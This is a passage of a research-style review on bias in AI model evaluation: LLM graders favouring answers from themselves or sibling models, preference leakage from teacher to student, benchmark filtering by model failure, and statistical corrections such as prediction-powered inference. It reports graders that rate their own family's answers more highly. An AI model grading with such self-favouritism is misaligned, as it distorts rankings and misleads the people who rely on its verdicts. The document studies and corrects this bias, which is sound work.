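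That doesn't establish that predictability causes 61% of the bias, because a grader's family may share its ideas about what a good answer contains, which would make the answers both more predictable and more highly rated. Predictability also doesn't explain all of the bias. Among the answers most predictable to each grader, Pombal and colleagues still found a self-preference ratio of 1.48 on LiveCodeBench. A better test would be an experiment that changes an answer's predictability but not its quality, which Awuni's team calls for.

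The older explanation is that graders favour answers they recognise as their own. Pombal's team asked nine graders whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that a grader correctly claimed as its own and 0.72 for those it failed to recognise. This fits the theory, but graders may also be more willing to claim programs that look right to them, so approval could be causing the apparent recognition. Chae's labels show that telling a grader it wrote something can change the score, but not that graders work out authorship when they aren't told.

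Shared training would give related models similar mistakes and similar tastes. The medical study offers a way to judge its importance, because each model had one sibling in the panel. Graders placed answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than unrelated graders did, an average that covers both the grader's own answers and its sibling's. Let s be the preference for oneself and f the preference for the sibling, both measured against unrelated graders. Then

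(s + f) / 2 = 1.27 and s − f/7 = 1.22

where the second equation reflects the fact that one of the seven "other" graders is the sibling. The solution is about 1.4 places for s and 1.2 for f. If both published averages cover the same rankings, graders favoured a sibling almost as much as themselves. Whatever causes the bias is therefore mostly something that the siblings share, and replacing a grader with another model from the same company would achieve little.

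### Preference leakage

Models can also be related without belonging to the same family. Developers often have a strong model write training examples for a smaller one, and the smaller model learns some of its teacher's phrasing and mistakes. If evaluators later use the teacher as the grader, the student has an advantage. Li, Sun and colleagues named this problem in *Preference Leakage* (2025). According to Pombal and colleagues' summary, they found that graders can favour models trained on data the graders generated.

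The student corresponds to model C in the first section's copying calculation, which outscored an equally accurate rival because its errors resembled those of the model that produced the labels. As with other circular labels, new test questions don't remove this advantage. The teacher and the student may also come from different companies, so their names can't be relied on to reveal the connection.

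None of the family comparisons above traced where the models' training data came from. Some graders treated as unrelated may therefore have generated training data for the models they graded, in which case the comparisons underestimate the bias.

### Does a grader from another company solve it?

An outside grader removes the most direct form of self-preference, which is worth doing when a few points decide a ranking, but it does not provide an independent label. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine graders from seven companies on language-understanding questions, each answered by 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the graders' errors correlated at 0.39 on average. By the formula in the first section, the nine graders were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The last four added only 0.2 to that figure.

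The nine-grader panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single grader was right on 71.8%. On two other question sets, the best grader beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine graders agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or by more elaborate methods, recovered at most 11% of the difference between the panel and nine independent graders.

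Those figures somewhat understate the value of panels. Kohli deliberately included questions that divide people and counted the majority's answer as correct however narrow the majority, so some of the shared "errors" are defensible readings. Evaluators also can't usually tell in advance which grader will be best. But the correlation was just as high on a different task, in which graders chose between two responses and the panel was right about 93% of the time.

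Shared errors make a panel less reliable, but they favour a candidate only if it makes the same errors. A mixed panel can therefore reduce self-preference even when it adds little accuracy. In Pombal's study, a vote by graders from five model families lowered the self-preference ratio for four of the five graders on LiveCodeBench, and GPT-5's fell from 20.2 to 4.2. On IFEval, the reductions were too small to be sure they were real.

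The paper credits most of the benefit to including accurate graders. But the regression behind that claim predicts the self-preference of individual panel members, and in that regression self-preference rises with accuracy. A panel of the most accurate graders may therefore start with more bias to dilute.

The choice of panel can change which model wins. Awuni and colleagues found that panels in which one grader shared a family with one candidate reached a different outcome from a panel of all four families in 18.5% of comparisons. Favouritism does not explain all of these differences. The graders gave contradictory verdicts on 55% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, so any change of panel would have altered some results.

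Excluding every grader related to the answer being marked, a remedy from the previous section, can create a new unfairness. Suppose three companies each supply a grader and a candidate, and the third company's grader marks everyone one point too low. If no grader marks its own company's model, the first two candidates each lose half a point on average and the third loses nothing. Evaluators can avoid this by first subtracting each grader's average mark from its marks. That average should cover the same candidates for every grader.

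Changing the instructions helps less reliably. Yang and colleagues had graders choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then go with the majority. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. Most of the gain came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 70%. The other three must have improved by an average of between 10% and 19%, depending on how the team calculated the overall figure.

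Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before the verdict reduces a grader's self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that it reduces the harmful part. Roytburg's team found only limited evidence of a benefit, and in Pombal's tests, more reasoning made GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more accurate on IFEval but no less biased. A separate remedy is to estimate a grader's error rates and correct for them, which requires labels that no grader has influenced.

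### What evaluators should disclose

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for evaluations that use model graders, made up of five forms with 45 questions. Evaluators give the grader's family, version, size and settings, the date they used it and the full prompt. They also state whether they used one grader, a jury or a grader with human supervision, and how they checked the scores. The version and date matter because companies update or withdraw models without notice, and a later grader with the same name may have a different bias.

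None of the 45 questions covers whether the grader is related to the models it marks. A reader who knows the grader's family can sometimes work this out, but not if a developer trained a candidate model on the grader's outputs. Evaluators should therefore list the family and version of the grader and of each candidate. They should also state whether any candidate was trained on the grader's outputs, or that this is unknown, as it will be for many commercial models.

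They should also publish each grader's score for each candidate instead of only the panel's average. Readers can then compare the scores a model gets from its own family with those from unrelated graders, and recalculate the ranking without the related graders. For pairwise comparisons, Awuni's team recommends showing every pair in both orders and reporting how often the verdict changes. Chae's results are a reason to also report any wording in the prompt that tells the grader who wrote the answer. Systems that ask a model to review and improve its own draft often include such wording by design.

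## What happens when models decide which test items are kept or corrected?

Besides grading a test, models can shape it in two ways, even when people wrote every label. Benchmark builders sometimes recheck a reference label only where a model disagrees with it, which inflates that model's score. They also sometimes keep only the questions that models get wrong, which lowers those models' scores and raises the share of wrong answers in the key.

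### Discrepant analysis

In the 1990s, laboratories that test for infections had trouble measuring the accuracy of new DNA tests. These tests could detect infections that older methods missed, so a correct positive result could count as a false alarm. Many researchers responded with discrepant analysis, described in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (Lipman and Astles, 1998). They ran the new test and an older method on every specimen, then used a third test wherever the two disagreed. Where the two agreed, they assumed that both were right. *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (Hadgu, 1996) criticised the use of this method to estimate the accuracy of DNA tests for chlamydia.

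The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also advises against correcting results only where two tests disagree. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example in which a new test and an older method agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. A perfect third test settles the nine disagreements and sides with the new test in eight of them. Correcting the older method's results to match the third test raises agreement to 99.5%. But both original tests are wrong about seven other people, whom nobody rechecks, so the new test is really right about 212 people, or 96.4%. Sensitivity is distorted the most, because the new test appears to detect 97.8% of the people with the condition but really detects 86.3%.

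Rechecking can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so apparent agreement can only rise, even if the third test is poor. The FDA points out that a coin flip would raise it too. In this example, flipping a coin for each of the nine people would raise agreement to about 98% on average, which is higher than the new test's true accuracy.

Some researchers kept using the method. The 2009 study *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* reported that a new test's sensitivity for one bacterium rose from 91% to 100% after rechecking, and its specificity from 96% to 100%. The published number of positives found by the new test also rose from 12 to 14, although correcting the reference results can't change that number.

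Other researchers now recheck disagreements without changing the score. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a 2026 study of a test for respiratory infections, reported 86 disagreements between the new test and the comparison test. A third test agreed with the new one in 55 of them. The researchers did not reclassify any results, because the third test could also be wrong and they had used it only on disagreements. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* followed the same policy. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* lists "discrepant testing" as one way a study can introduce bias.

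### How corrected labels can make a score worse

Benchmark builders repeat the mistake when they recheck only the labels that a model disagrees with. Suppose a test has 1,000 items. The labels are wrong on 100 items and the model is wrong on 100, and on 60 items both give the same wrong answer. Rechecking only the disagreements would miss those 60 label errors.

| Label | Model | Items | Does anyone recheck the label? | Result for the model after correction |
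|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 860 | No | Correct |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Yes | Correct |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | Yes | Wrong |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 60 | No | Correct |

The model's true accuracy is 90%. It scores 92% before the correction and 96% after a perfect recheck of all 80 disagreements. The recheck cuts the label errors from 100 to 60, but the score is now six points too high instead of two, because every remaining wrong label matches the model's wrong answer.

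Using a second model to flag disagreements helps only if its errors differ from the first model's. If an equally accurate second model repeats only 30 of the 60 shared errors, people who check its disagreements will find the other 30, and the first model's score will fall to 93%.

The recheck is still useful for finding bad labels. According to the FDA, a reliable third test can show which of two methods is right more often when they disagree, but not how much more often it is right overall. Similarly, an audit guided by a model can prove that a benchmark has at least 40 wrong labels, but it can't measure the model's accuracy.

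### An audit that checked only failures

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each of the 58,752 answers against a reference answer or a short list of requirements.

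To check the grader, the team had Claude Fable 5.2 review answers that had been marked wrong. It read one such answer for each combination of model and question, together with the reference answer. Weighted for repeated failures, the answers it flagged as possibly correct made up 3% of the 5,552 marked wrong. This is good evidence that the grader seldom failed a correct answer, although the reviewer may have deferred to the reference answer.

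The audit did not cover the roughly 52,900 answers that the grader had passed. If the grader had wrongly passed only 1% of them, there would be about 529 errors in the models' favour, roughly three times the number of flagged failures (about 167). The true rate may be far lower, because these questions have short, objective answers. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that a grader from a single model family could favour models from the same company, and an audit of failures alone can't detect undeserved passes.

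### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Benchmark builders discard questions that current models can answer because older tests have become too easy. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) notes that language models now score above 90% on popular benchmarks, which leaves little room to measure progress. This filtering makes a test harder, but it also keeps almost every question with a wrong answer key.

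Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys. The filter models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions and match none of the wrong keys. The filter removes the questions whose keys the models match, which leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%, and a model that answered all 240 remaining questions correctly would score only 79%.

If w is the share of wrong keys at the start and s is the share of sound questions that the models solve, then

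share of wrong keys after filtering = w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − s))

The problem gets worse as models improve. If the filter models solve 95% of the sound questions, 51% of the surviving questions would have wrong answer keys, even though the question writers make mistakes at the same rate as before.

Keeping only the questions that every filter model gets wrong removes those models' successes from the test. Selection in clinical genetics distorts a test in the opposite direction, removing the predictor's failures, because variants that need the predictor's support to be classified drop out when it misses them. Filtering by failure also discards any question whose answer key repeats a filter model's mistake, since the model appears to have answered correctly. This removes one kind of circular label but keeps the wrong keys that no filter model matched.

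Such a filter can also save work. In the example, all 50 wrong keys are among the 240 surviving questions, so an expert can find them by checking a quarter of the original set. The harm comes from publishing the surviving questions without that check.

### Humanity's Last Exam

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known test built this way, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. They logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 questions got past the filter models to human review. If 3% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and the filter caught none of them, 2,100 of the roughly 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 16%, would have been faulty.

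Reviewers could miss a plausible but wrong answer key, because they did not have to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes. That rule is understandable for questions that only a few specialists can answer.

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Phan and colleagues report lower figures from their own checks, in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count, so part of the gap depends on how one counts dissent.

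An expert who disagrees with the answer key may be wrong. But if the experts were right about the 15.4%, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 85%. Score differences between models close to 85% might then mainly reflect which models happened to repeat the key's mistakes, though differences well below that level would still be informative.

According to Scale Labs, the organisers also ran a second filter, using models with web search to find questions whose answers could be looked up, and replaced some of the questions they removed with others from a backup pool. This makes the exam a better test of reasoning, but puts models that search like the filter models at a disadvantage.

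The exam's published results include the models used to filter its questions. When the exam came out, every model scored in single digits on the full set, and the filter models did so partly because of how the organisers chose the questions. The organisers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version. More accurate answer keys would raise the highest score a model can reach, but they wouldn't restore the questions that were removed because the original filter models answered them correctly.

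### A milder filter in Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues used a less demanding filter. A question qualified if any of five models, given four tries each, failed it at least once. If every try had an independent 3% chance of failure, 46% of questions would qualify. Many questions could therefore qualify because of an occasional error, while those with a wrong answer key would qualify almost every time.

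The team then took more care over the answer keys by having four people answer the original version of each question without seeing any model's answer. It dropped 64 of 315 questions because fewer than three of the four had matched the key. The team also wrote variants of each question, and called an original and its variants a family. An audit of the remaining 251 families removed another 115, or 46%, for reasons that included ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, trouble with the grader and variants that had changed the task.

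So the 46% is not the rate of wrong keys. When people's answers to the original questions did not match the key, a reviewer blamed the question or the key in only 4 of 248 cases. Most of the defects were probably in the variants or the grading, unless the reviewer trusted the keys too much. Either way, the filter let many faulty items through, and a team that skipped the audit would have published them.

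Nobody outside the team tried the variants, which make up three quarters of the final exam. Indirect evidence suggests that their answer keys are about as good as those of the originals. If the variants had more wrong keys, models would appear to fail them more often than the originals. But among the top 12 models, the original was the most-failed of the four versions in about a quarter of the families with a failure, as expected if all four were equally sound.

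Even a few wrong keys would matter because the exam's reliability measure gives a model credit for a family only if it answers all four versions correctly in each of four tries. If 1% of the keys were wrong and each was in a different family, a perfect model would lose about 4% of the families. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, scored 92.4%, so wrong keys at that rate could account for about half of its shortfall. They would explain almost none of the failures of the weakest model, which scored 18.6%.

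### Is filtering fair between models?

Filtering test questions with a model penalises similar models. If three models each solve 80% of a set of sound questions, and we keep only the questions that the first model fails, the first model scores zero. If the second model's errors correlate with the first's at 0.5, the joint-error formula from the first section gives it a score of 40%. If the third model's errors are independent of the first's, it still scores 80%. A weaker model that solves only 60% of the original questions, also with errors independent of the first's, would score 60% and rank above the second model.

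In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed the examples that a given model found easy from existing test sets, and repeated this with 18 models. Stronger filter models produced harder tests, but the rankings of the evaluated models were unstable and depended heavily on the choice of filter model. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators disagreed, as one would expect if a model's failure on an example is partly a sign that the label is doubtful. These models are old, but the arithmetic behind the result does not depend on how capable a model is.

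Kelly and colleagues avoided the most direct penalty by leaving the filter models out of the main ranking. Of the 18 models they ranked, 16 were released after they had finished collecting questions. They also point out that these models do about equally well on the original questions and the variants. That comparison can't detect a bias from filtering, because they had filtered both sets.

Newer models may still inherit weaknesses from the filter models. The panel that screened the variants had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. A question that only OpenAI's models tend to fail was therefore less likely to enter the exam than one that only Anthropic's models tend to fail. In the results, OpenAI had five of the top eight models, and Anthropic's best came ninth. The panel's makeup can't explain the whole ranking, since Google had as many models on it as Anthropic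 and did better. But some of OpenAI's lead could come from the filter, and the overall scores aren't enough to tell how much.

The team could test this by scoring the models separately on the questions that each company's filter models failed. If Anthropic's new models did unusually badly on questions that only older Anthropic models failed, that would be evidence of an inherited disadvantage. Questions that several companies' models failed would give a fairer comparison.

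### Remedies

When labels are corrected with a model's help, the simplest remedy is to recheck a random share of the items where the model and the labels agree, in addition to those where they disagree. The FDA regards this as necessary for an unbiased estimate, along with a reliable method for the recheck. In the example with 1,000 items, the model and the labels agree on 920, of which 60 are wrong. Rechecking 200 of these 920 at random would reveal about 13 errors, which implies about 60 in all, with a standard error of 14. Counting these as model errors lowers the score from 96% to about 90%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. Including the 80 disagreements, this takes 280 rechecks instead of 1,000.

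The people rechecking items should not know where the model's answer matches the existing label. They should answer each item before seeing either, to avoid anchoring.

Builders of filtered tests can filter with models they will not rank, as Kelly's team did. This removes the direct penalty but not the penalty for related models, so the filter panel should also draw equally on the companies whose models will be ranked. Publishing which filter models failed each question would let others check for any remaining imbalance. Builders also need experts to verify the answer keys of the surviving questions, and should set the time for each check according to the question instead of using a fixed limit.

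Builders can also report results for the unfiltered set of questions without keeping every easy one. In the example with 240 failures and 760 successes, they could keep all 240 failures and a random 76 of the successes, and count each of the 76 ten times. The weighted score would estimate how a model does on the original 1,000 questions, and the 240 would still provide a hard test. Questions with wrong keys would make up about 5% of the weighted score, compared with a fifth of the score on the 240 alone.

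The weighted score would also help readers interpret results like those in Humanity's First Exam. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they chose questions to expose models' weaknesses rather than sample everyday requests, so their figures don't show how often the models fail on easy questions in ordinary use.

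## Can statistics correct scores that rest on model-made labels?

Evaluators often have thousands of verdicts from a model grader but can pay for only a few hundred human labels. Several statistical methods use the human labels to measure the grader's mistakes and then correct the evaluated model's average score. Some of these corrections are provably unbiased even with a poor grader, but only if the grader did not influence the human labels.

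### Correcting for known error rates

The oldest method comes from epidemiology. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how many are ill, and gave the necessary adjustment. For a model grader, sensitivity is the share of right answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. The correction is

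true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A model that got every answer wrong would still score 1 − specificity, because the grader passes some wrong answers. A model that got every answer right would score only the grader's sensitivity. The formula rescales the range between these two scores to 0–100%.

Suppose a grader passes 70% of the answers from each of two models, one of which is the grader's own model. It passes 90% of the right answers from both, but it passes a larger share of the wrong answers from its own model.

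| | Grader's own model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 70% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 60% | 80% |
| Corrected rate | 0.30 / 0.50 = 60% | 0.50 / 0.70 = 71% |

The raw scores are tied, but the other model is 11 points better. If the evaluators had measured the grader's errors only on the other model's answers and used those rates for both, both models would have had a corrected score of 71%. They therefore have to estimate the error rates separately for each model.

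If the grader's error rates were the same for every model, the raw scores would rank the models correctly, given enough items, but make the gaps between them look too small. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 5.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that does not need the grader's sensitivity or specificity. Evaluators average the grader's scores over many items. They then have people label a small random sample, and add the average gap between the human labels and the grader's scores on that sample:

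estimate = average grader score + average of (human label − grader score)

Suppose the grader passes 70% of 10,000 answers from its own model. People label another 400 answers chosen at random and find 60% of them right, while the grader passes 70% of the same 400. The average gap between the human labels and the grader's is −10 points, so the corrected estimate is 60%.

The estimate is unbiased because the average gap in a random sample equals, in expectation, the average gap across all items. Correcting for the gap therefore removes, in expectation, any bias the grader adds to the first average. Survey statisticians have long used this calculation for averages, and it also works for marks on a scale.

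The variance of the estimate is

variance of the grader's scores / N + variance of (human label − grader score) / n

where N is the number of items with only a grader's score and n is the number of human labels. N is usually large, so the precision depends mostly on the number of human labels and on how much the gap varies from item to item. A grader that gave every answer exactly one mark too many would do no harm, because the gap would never vary. An erratic grader can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone.

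*PPI++* (2023) fixes that problem by choosing how much weight to give the grader's scores. If the scores carry little information, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels.

The standard errors below, in percentage points, are for the two models in the example, each with 400 human labels and 10,000 grader scores.

| Method | Grader's own model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
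| Human labels alone | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| The same with a tuned weight | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Here the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the grader, because it divides by 0.5 or 0.7, which magnifies the random error. For the other model, whose raw score is only 1.4 points too low, the correction would usually make the estimate worse.

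Evaluators must also keep the 400 labels out of the grader's development. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the predictions have to be independent of the data used for the estimate. If a team rewrites the prompt until the grader agrees with those labels, the gap on the sample will understate the gap elsewhere, so tuning the prompt requires separate labels.

### Can models share one set of error rates?

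The Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid when the labelled sample contains a different mix of right and wrong answers from the test, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) emphasises this advantage. If 50% of the labelled answers were right instead of 60%, prediction-powered inference would put the grader's own model at 55%, while Rogan-Gladen would still give 60%.

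Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether a grader's error rates can be measured once and reused for every new model. The test used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with a known answer key. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. According to the answer key, Gemma 3 scored 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 in biology.

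| Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The raw verdicts ranked the models in the wrong order, and the shared correction increased the error from 17.5 to 37.8 points with Mistral Large as the grader and from 16.3 to 26.6 points with Gemma 4. Both graders could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a grader that does no better than chance, was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma 3, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. Favouritism within a model family doesn't explain the result, since Mistral Large, which is unrelated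 to Gemma 3, made much the same mistake as Gemma 4.

Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left intervals too wide to be useful. Tuned prediction-powered inference produced the right order but overstated the lead. Fiedler reports four intervals for it, and three of them, including two with twice as many labels, miss the true value. The overstatement was about the same with both graders, which suggests that an unrepresentative labelled sample caused it.

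In the mathematics results, the two models were practically tied, and a check found no significant difference in the grader's error rates between them. Using the same error rates for both models, a common shortcut, still gave Qwen a significant lead of 8.9 points with one grader and 5.7 with the other. Prediction-powered inference put the lead at under one point. A non-significant difference in error rates is therefore not enough to justify sharing them.

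### Design-based supervised learning

Social scientists have the same problem when they label documents with a language model and then look for patterns in the labels. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which 90% of the model's labels were right. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time contained it only 40% of the time.

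High accuracy doesn't prevent this, because the errors may be related to whatever the researcher is studying. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 15% of one group's posts as hate speech and 5% of another group's, and the groups are equally large. If it makes no other mistakes, it is 90% accurate but creates a 10-point difference between the groups. Similarly, in a model comparison, a grader that is lenient towards one model creates a difference between the models.

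The team's remedy, design-based supervised learning, replaces each label with an adjusted value:

adjusted value = predicted label + (expert label − predicted label) / probability of an expert check

Documents that no expert checked keep their predicted label. If experts check one document in ten, each correction is multiplied by ten to account for the nine documents that nobody checked. The adjusted value for a single document can fall far outside the scale, such as 10 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the values are right on average, so researchers can use them in an ordinary regression. Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets and found that the estimates had little bias and the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

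The method lets experts check some kinds of items more often than others, for instance half of those on which two graders disagree and a twentieth of the rest. The only conditions on sampling are that researchers know each item's probability of being checked and that this probability is never zero. Discrepant analysis, described in the previous section, breaks the second condition because nobody rechecks the items on which the two tests agree.

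*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assume that evaluators choose tasks or pairs of models without regard to earlier preferences. A leaderboard that collects more human votes on close contests breaks this assumption and needs one of the newer methods designed for adaptively collected data.

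### Accepting a small bias for more precision

With very few human labels, an unbiased estimate may be too noisy to be useful. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives up strict unbiasedness. Its method, constrained maximum likelihood, estimates the model's failure rate and the grader's error rates together by finding the values that best explain all the human and grader labels. The grader's error rates must fall within a plausible range calculated from the human labels. This range narrows as people label more items.

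The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with versions of prediction-powered inference and similar methods, roughly what 10% more human labels would achieve. A second version estimates error rates separately for items on which the grader is more or less confident. In a test on unsafe answers, it lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30%, roughly what 40% more labels would achieve. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

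In the main tests, the graders were much larger than the models they graded. For example, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters graded a model with 7 billion. The results therefore provide little evidence about grading a model as strong as the grader.

The drawback is that the estimate may be biased if the true error rates fall outside the assumed range. Shen and colleagues prove that when the assumed rates are fixed and wrong, more data does not remove the bias. An error in the assumed false-alarm rate matters most when failures are rare. If a model fails 5% of the time, such an error biases the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in the assumed detection rate. Their proofs do not cover the ranges they use, which come from the same human labels as the estimate.

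### How many human labels can a grader save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit for scores that are either right or wrong. In their setting, evaluators have n random items with both a true score and a grader's score, plus N other random items, independent of the first set, with only a grader's score. Let b be the model's true average score, and let the agreement be the share of items on which the grader's score matches the true one. The model's average score and the grader's sensitivity and specificity all lie strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem is:

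if 0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's scores and the true scores. They also prove that no unbiased estimate that uses only these scores can make the human labels worth more than 1 / (1 − ρ²) times their number. Under the theorem's condition, that factor is at most 2. However many verdicts the grader gives, it can save at most half of the human labels.

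A grader that passes everything would have an agreement of exactly b, since it would be right whenever the model was right, but its verdicts would contain no information. The theorem therefore applies to graders whose agreement is no higher than this grader's.

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time. A grader that passes 92% of its right answers and fails 52% of its wrong ones agrees with human labels 90% of the time, but its ρ² is only 0.10, so 400 human labels would be worth about 445. A grader that failed every wrong answer and as many right ones would come close to the limit, making 400 labels worth about 760.

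Dorner and colleagues summarise the condition as the judge being no more accurate than the model. This summary is exact when the task is to sort items into two classes and the grader's own answers serve as labels. In other tasks, checking an answer may be easier than producing it, so the agreement can exceed b even if the grader would answer less accurately than the model. The limit then doesn't apply, but the reduction in labels needed may still be small. In the earlier example, the grader's agreement on its own model's answers is 78% and the model's true score is 60%, yet 400 labels combined with unlimited grader scores give only the precision of 560 labels alone.

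The team also calculated the largest possible savings on real data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the savings factor stayed below 2 except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged pairs of chatbot answers, it sometimes came close to 2 but never reached it. The theorem also applies to newer models, because it depends only on how the grader compares with the model it judges.

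There are some ways around the limit. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the model could in principle raise the factor to 4. Asking the grader for a probability instead of a verdict helped on MMLU, although prediction-powered inference then has a similar limit of 2. The theorem covers only unbiased estimates, so it doesn't apply to methods that accept some bias, such as constrained maximum likelihood.

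### Removing a known bias without human labels

Because human labels are expensive, evaluators sometimes correct a grader for a known preference, such as one for long answers. Correcting for length works only if length is unrelated to quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that it helped on LLMBar, a test in which length was misleading. The correction hurt on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, because people also rated longer summaries higher, with a correlation of 0.79 between length and the human score.

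The correction also slightly worsened results on a third dataset, Nectar, where the share of the two best answers that the judge identified fell from 0.58 to 0.52. But Nectar's reference rankings came from GPT-4, which itself rates detailed answers higher. The fall may mean that longer answers were better, or only that GPT-4 rated them higher. Labels from people who hadn't seen GPT-4's rankings could show which.

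### When the human labels are not independent

Every correction that uses human labels adjusts the average to what the human checkers would have said. If the checkers see the grader's verdicts, they will repeat some of its mistakes in their labels, as the experiments on anchoring showed.

In a hypothetical example, a grader judges 1,000 answers from its own model, whose true rate is 60%. The checkers see each verdict and agree with half of the wrong ones.

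| Grader's verdict | Answers | Called right by independent checkers | Called right by influenced checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a right answer | 540 | 540 | 540 |
| Fails a right answer | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Passes a wrong answer | 160 | 0 | 80 |
| Fails a wrong answer | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 650 |

Measured against the influenced labels, the grader's sensitivity appears to be 95.4% and its specificity 77.1%. With these figures, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a corrected rate of 65%. Prediction-powered inference gives 65% too, since the average gap is now −5 points instead of −10. In general, if the checkers follow a share f of the grader's errors,

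corrected rate = true rate + f × (raw rate − true rate)

If the checkers also follow half the errors for the other model, its corrected rate is 70.7%, and the gap between the two models is 5.7 points instead of 11.4.

The damage is hard to see because the influenced labels make the grader look better. Its apparent agreement with the checkers rises from 78% to 89%, and 400 labels seem as informative as 930, instead of 560. The 95% interval runs from about 62% to 68%, which excludes the true rate of 60%.

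A share of one half is plausible for mistakes that take expertise to spot, since workers in the company-report experiment missed more than half of such mistakes.

### Is model judging circular by construction?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that no calibration of the evaluator can help. They consider systems in which one language model makes a claim and a second, presented as an expert tool, assesses it. The software records the second model's opinion as an observation and then treats the claim as better supported. But neither model has observed anything new, so the opinion is as unsupported as the claim.

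They prove that such circular support is unavoidable under three assumptions:

- The system treats the outputs of models and of tools as interchangeable statements.
- It accepts any tool's result as an observation, whether the tool is a database or a language model.
- Statements generated by models can influence which statements the system accepts.

Their paper concludes that better models, model judges and evaluator calibration are all unable to remove the problem.

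The conclusion about calibration is too broad. By the paper's own definition, a step adds support if it brings in new observations or a validated rule of inference. A random sample of independent human labels supplies new observations, and the proof that prediction-powered inference is unbiased validates the rule. The method also avoids the second assumption, because it never treats a grader's verdict as an observation, and its estimate would be unbiased even if the verdicts were random.

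The argument does apply when the calibration labels come from another model, or from people who defer to the grader. If the checkers repeat all of the grader's errors, f is 1 and the "corrected" rate equals the raw one, so calibration adds no information about the model.

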